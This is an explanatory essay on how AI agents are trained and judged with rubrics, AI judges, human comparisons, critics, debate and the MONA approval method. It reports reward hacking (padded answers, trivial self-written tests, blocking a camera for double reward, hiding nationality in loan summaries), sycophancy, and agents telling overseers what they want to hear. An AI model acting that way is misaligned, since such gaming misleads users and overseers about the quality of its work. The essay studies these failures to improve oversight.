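Training against a flawed score can do much more damage than this. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model tested on 320 questions before and after training. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four changed from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon.

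One remedy, tested in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Leaving out 30% to 50% of them worked best. Results scored by a stronger judge improved by up to 3% on a difficult version of HealthBench and up to 7% on research questions.

### What the criteria leave out

Some developers hope that rubrics will make almost any work verifiable. Rubrics make grading somewhat more consistent. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, models trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them. Rubrics raised the score for every judge but narrowed the range only slightly. In *DR Tulu*, replacing the GPT models with the much weaker Qwen3-8B, as both judge and rubric writer, lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

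But judges can apply a rubric consistently and still prefer worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

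The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was on being correct or avoiding something. A model can meet many of the criteria for inclusion by writing more, and the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented this. They also did not have people compare the answers, so the panel's biases may have affected the result. But a general preference for length cannot explain it, because the panel preferred the shorter answers when it judged without the rubric.

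One response is to add criteria that penalize mistakes, but someone has to anticipate the mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without these pitfall criteria. They suspect that the language model that wrote them could not predict which mistakes would matter. *DR Tulu* avoids some of this difficulty by having GPT-4.1 write criteria after seeing what the agent does, but GPT-4.1 still has to recognize a fault before adding a criterion for it. In the bus example, it would have to identify the depot's power supply as important.

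Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks where part of the work has a definite answer. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which training on both kinds of reward worked better than training on either alone. Some of the criteria in *GDP.xlsx* require an answer to list every correct item, such as every overdue invoice in a workbook, and nothing else. These criteria catch both omissions and padding, but they work only because the workbook determines the complete list, and nobody can write such a list of the considerations that belong in a report on electric buses.

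## What human judgement adds, and where it fails

A person reading the report on electric buses can object that the depot has too little power, even though no criterion mentions it. People can contribute this kind of judgement at several points:

| Role | What the person supplies | Example | What increases the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining success | The goal itself | A maintainer lists the faults that should block a merge | More tasks |
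| Comparing attempts | A ranking | An expert picks the better of two reports | More attempts |
| Marking the faulty step | The place where an attempt went wrong | An annotator finds the first mistake in a mathematical solution | Longer attempts |
| Approving plans | A forecast, before the agent acts | An engineer rejects a plan to edit the display code | More decisions |
| Auditing judges | An estimate of a judge model's errors | A doctor marks a sample of answers again | Changes in the agent or the judge |

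Defining success can take little human time per attempt because one definition serves every attempt at a task. A FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours to write, which is about two and a half minutes per attempt if an agent tries it a thousand times. The other roles for human judgement require someone to look at what the agent did or plans to do.

### Comparing short clips

People may not need to see much of an agent's behaviour to judge it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari video games without showing them the real score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, then chose the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them.

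A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. It treated a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its steps:

**score of a clip = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_k, a_k)**

The model could therefore reward every step, although nobody had judged steps one at a time.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. On the seven Atari games, agents matched or beat ordinary training in some cases, but even with 5,500 comparisons per game, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In less than an hour, a one-legged robot also learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips, a behaviour that would be hard to describe in a reward formula.

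Christiano and colleagues compromised on the length of the clips they showed people. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that people find it hard to judge a single action when a robot has many joints and an unfamiliar shape. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip was more informative than a single frame, but each additional frame helped less. They also found that viewers needed some time to understand the situation, however short the clip was. They therefore chose roughly the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

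Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips instead, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Comparing clips also narrows down where the good or bad behaviour occurred, which comparing whole attempts does not.

The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it returned the ball the same way over and over. As an agent changes, it reaches situations that the reward model was not trained on.

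This efficiency is hard to reproduce with language-model agents. A viewer can see within two seconds that a robot is falling over, but a short extract from a code repair may look just as sensible when the agent is fixing the wrong function. Evaluators therefore usually judge the finished work.

### Judging whole projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. It contains 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Professionals had taken a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours to complete the original work. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

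The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project but often found them insufficient, because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators instead judge the work as a whole and write a justification.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were obvious. Of the agents' submissions, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Failures included an eight-second video when the request was for eight minutes.

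Success rates have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the Center for AI Safety also gave agents better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticize their work.

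Even a high score on this index would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well-defined and relatively self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

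### How far evaluators agree

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept an agent's work. This is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because nearly all of the work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects, without looking at them, would agree 94.2% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so a high agreement rate on the work of today's best agents would be much stronger evidence.

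The researchers expect evaluators to agree less as the work becomes more complex, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Evaluators already found it harder to compare two agents' work. They could choose either agent or call a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

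Adding evaluators reduces the effect of random disagreement but not of mistakes they share. If all three evaluators overlook the same flaw, they will reward the agent for it.

### What human review costs

Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to reach an accept-or-reject verdict and 17.4 minutes to compare two agents. Comparing two agents took over 200 times as long as comparing two robot clips. At 17.4 minutes each, 5,500 comparisons would take nearly 1,600 hours.

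Reinforcement learning needs many more verdicts than a test does. The ThinkingBox experiment on office work used 7,200 attempts. If three people had each spent 11.4 minutes on every attempt, the judging would have taken about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At the same pace, judging each of the 5.3 million attempts used to train R1-Zero once would take about a million hours.

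These figures cover only the finished work. To find the step that went wrong, a person may also have to read the trajectory. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the 100,000 tokens of the calendar repair would take five hours to read, and a trajectory of 300,000 tokens would take 15. A reviewer can skim much of the tool output, but may miss the decisive line by doing so.

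If developers leave most of the scoring to a reward model or judge, people's remaining job is to check whether its scores are still right.

### Auditing an automated judge

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the evaluation of Remote Labor Index projects. Its judge was an agent that opened both pieces of work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the newer one. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

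| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Smallest possible share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted everything that people accepted. If the judge rejected some of that work, an even larger share of its acceptances was wrong.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for tracking relative progress. As a training reward, though, it would mostly have reinforced work that people rejected.

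In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect its shape. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an AI judge tends to have the same weakness as the agent it is judging.

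A hurried person could make the same mistake. The obvious failures of 2025, such as corrupted files, were easy to find, but better agents produce work that looks finished, and the remaining flaws are often visible only on close inspection. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a closer look at how the ring held the stone showed that the design was still unprofessional.

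People can audit a judge by checking a random sample of the work it accepted. With 100 pieces, they can estimate the share that was wrongly accepted with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which takes 19 hours at 11.4 minutes per piece. The developer has to repeat the audit during training because the agent can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as happened in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

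### Critics and debates

Critique assistance can also reduce the time people spend reviewing. A second model examines the work and lists possible faults, and a person checks them. If the model flags five passages of 500 tokens each in a 300,000-token trajectory, a person can read them in about seven and a half minutes, compared with 15 hours for the whole trajectory.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. One model might argue that the calendar repair is correct, while the other points out that the agent deleted a failing test at turn 38. The judge then needs to check only that turn. Debate depends on true objections being easier to demonstrate than false ones. If the fault lies in how 20 harmless-looking edits work together, there may be no single passage that settles the argument.

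The Center for AI Safety used a critic to help the agent rather than the human evaluators. The critic opened the agent's files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's instructions. The agent then revised its work until it passed the critic's review or the budget ran out. The researchers found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but they did not report how much of the improvement came from the critic.

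Critics can fail in the same way as judges. A critic that cannot operate a 3D program will not notice a faked picture, and a person who relies on its list of flaws may inspect the work less carefully than they would have without it. Both sides in a debate can have the same weakness. Critics can also raise false objections, which take time to check.

### Approving a step before seeing its result

People can also judge an action before anyone knows how it turns out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this to prevent an agent from learning a multi-step plan that exploits its reward. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step immediately and ignores all later rewards. An overseer forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead:

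**ordinary training maximizes: reward now + expected later rewards**

**MONA maximizes: reward now + overseer's approval now**

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. The table gives invented rewards for two decisions, the choice of tests and the choice of design:

| Choice | Immediate reward, including approval | Expected later reward | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
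|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but trivial tests | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.9 |
| Conventional design | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Excellent design that looks like a mistake | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the program will pass them easily. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer such tests, even when the overseer has not noticed that they are trivial. But it also teaches the agent to avoid an excellent design when the overseer does not see its value.

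The researchers tested MONA in three environments. The first was a programming task like this one, in which a small Gemini model wrote up to ten tests and then the program. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

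In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, nationality still influenced the decisions through the wording of the summaries. Training with MONA prevented this, and the agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

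The third was a simple grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the attempt when a block went in. The ordinary agent obstructed the camera with a block and then pushed two blocks in for twice the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

MONA makes credit assignment easier because no one has to trace a final result back to individual steps. It also rules out one of the most accurate ways to measure credit, which is to have a fixed copy of the model finish the task. When the researchers based approval on this method in the loan task, the exploitation returned, because the agent learned to word its summaries in a way that influenced the copy. If the final reward is flawed, estimating each step's effect on it more accurately also teaches the agent to exploit the flaw more precisely.

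MONA's main drawback is lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an expert would not have approved it in advance. This loss would bring no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but it may be worth accepting when the reward is unreliable and a hidden failure would be serious. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

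MONA also does not prevent an agent from exploiting the reward in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that stores the expected answers. It could also tell the overseer what they want to hear. Letting the agent explain its actions may help the overseer understand them, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which gives the overseer more steps to approve.

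The experiments provide little evidence of how well people would do as overseers, because language models or programs supplied the approval in all three environments, and the two environments with language models had only two steps. In the grid, where the researchers could vary the quality of the forecasts, moderately bad forecasts still worked if the agent was allowed to look several steps ahead. A person forecasting the value of each turn in a long code repair might be more or less accurate than those forecasts.

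### Work that cannot be repeated

Forecasts are especially useful when the result takes months to arrive. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that current training methods work well only on tasks that are both checkable and "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt them in parallel from the same starting point.

Whether an agent has ordered a product online is easy to check, but a developer cannot send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of websites instead, which Patel says is slow and laborious for now. He expects this to become much easier as agents get better at programming.

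Nobody can build such a copy for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take years, and it depends on people and events that cannot be reproduced. If a company fails after two years, its founder cannot return to the third month, change one decision and see what would have happened. Eight agents could start eight companies, but the companies would have different customers and might compete with one another. GRPO's comparison between attempts would reflect those different circumstances as well as the agents' decisions.

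An experienced manager could judge an agent's plan before the agent acts, as in MONA. This provides feedback within minutes instead of years, but the agent learns what the manager believes will work, and nobody can test those beliefs quickly either.

AI companies hope to avoid much of this problem through generalization. As Patel describes their reasoning, an agent trained on millions of checkable tasks will learn general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress for weeks on a vaguely defined goal. It could then learn the details of a particular business from what it reads and experiences on the job, without any change to its weights. Training an agent might take far more examples than a person needs, but the company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

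Patel considers this an open question and has several doubts, one of which comes from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can get worse when they handle longer texts than they were trained on. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks may not transfer to long ones, and are even less likely to transfer to building a company, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was also talking about the length of texts, not the length of tasks.

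Direct experiments have not answered the question. The curriculum in *H1* helped only slightly on chains much longer than those in training, and Microsoft tested its office agent only on the kinds of work the agent was trained on.

The rise in the Remote Labor Index is more encouraging for the companies, because no program can fully check a ring design or an animated advertisement. But the rise doesn't show that training on checkable tasks produced the improvement, since developers also train models on human preferences and rubrics. The index also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, so it provides little evidence about the kinds of work Patel has in mind.

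Patel also worries that an agent may forget what it learns on the job. A model can use the record of its work so far, but that record takes up more and more memory, and what the model learns from it does not change its weights. Patel suggests on-policy self-distillation, which would train the original model to act more like the experienced one. This would require some way to tell whether the experience had taught the model anything useful, but it would not require a checkable result.

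### Learning from users

Users already provide some of this information. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. According to Patel, it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Paid evaluators could not produce that many judgements, and the programmers know what they are trying to write.

Accepting an edit shows that it looked useful at the time, not that it was correct. Suppose users accept 80% of correct edits that look familiar, 70% of faulty edits that look familiar and 50% of correct edits that look strange. Training on acceptance would favour the familiar faulty edits over the strange correct ones. Training on human feedback causes a similar problem in conversation. Farquhar and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way became sycophantic, telling users what they probably wanted to hear.

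A developer could wait to see whether a programmer later removes an edit, or ask users again once they know the result. Other researchers have proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give a verdict, to reduce sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the incentive for multi-step exploitation. A developer therefore has to decide whether it is more likely that people will misjudge an action before they see its result, or that the agent will learn to make the result look better than it is.

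Acceptance data also work best for a narrow task that millions of people do. Cursor's model makes one kind of prediction and learns from all its users. An agent in a single company would have to learn that company's customers, habits and recurring mistakes from far fewer examples.

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an agent might work alongside a person for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the model on what it had learned that week. This verdict would be easy to give, and it could cover work that no program can check. But it would be a single pass-or-fail reward for a whole week of decisions, with no second attempt at the same week for comparison.
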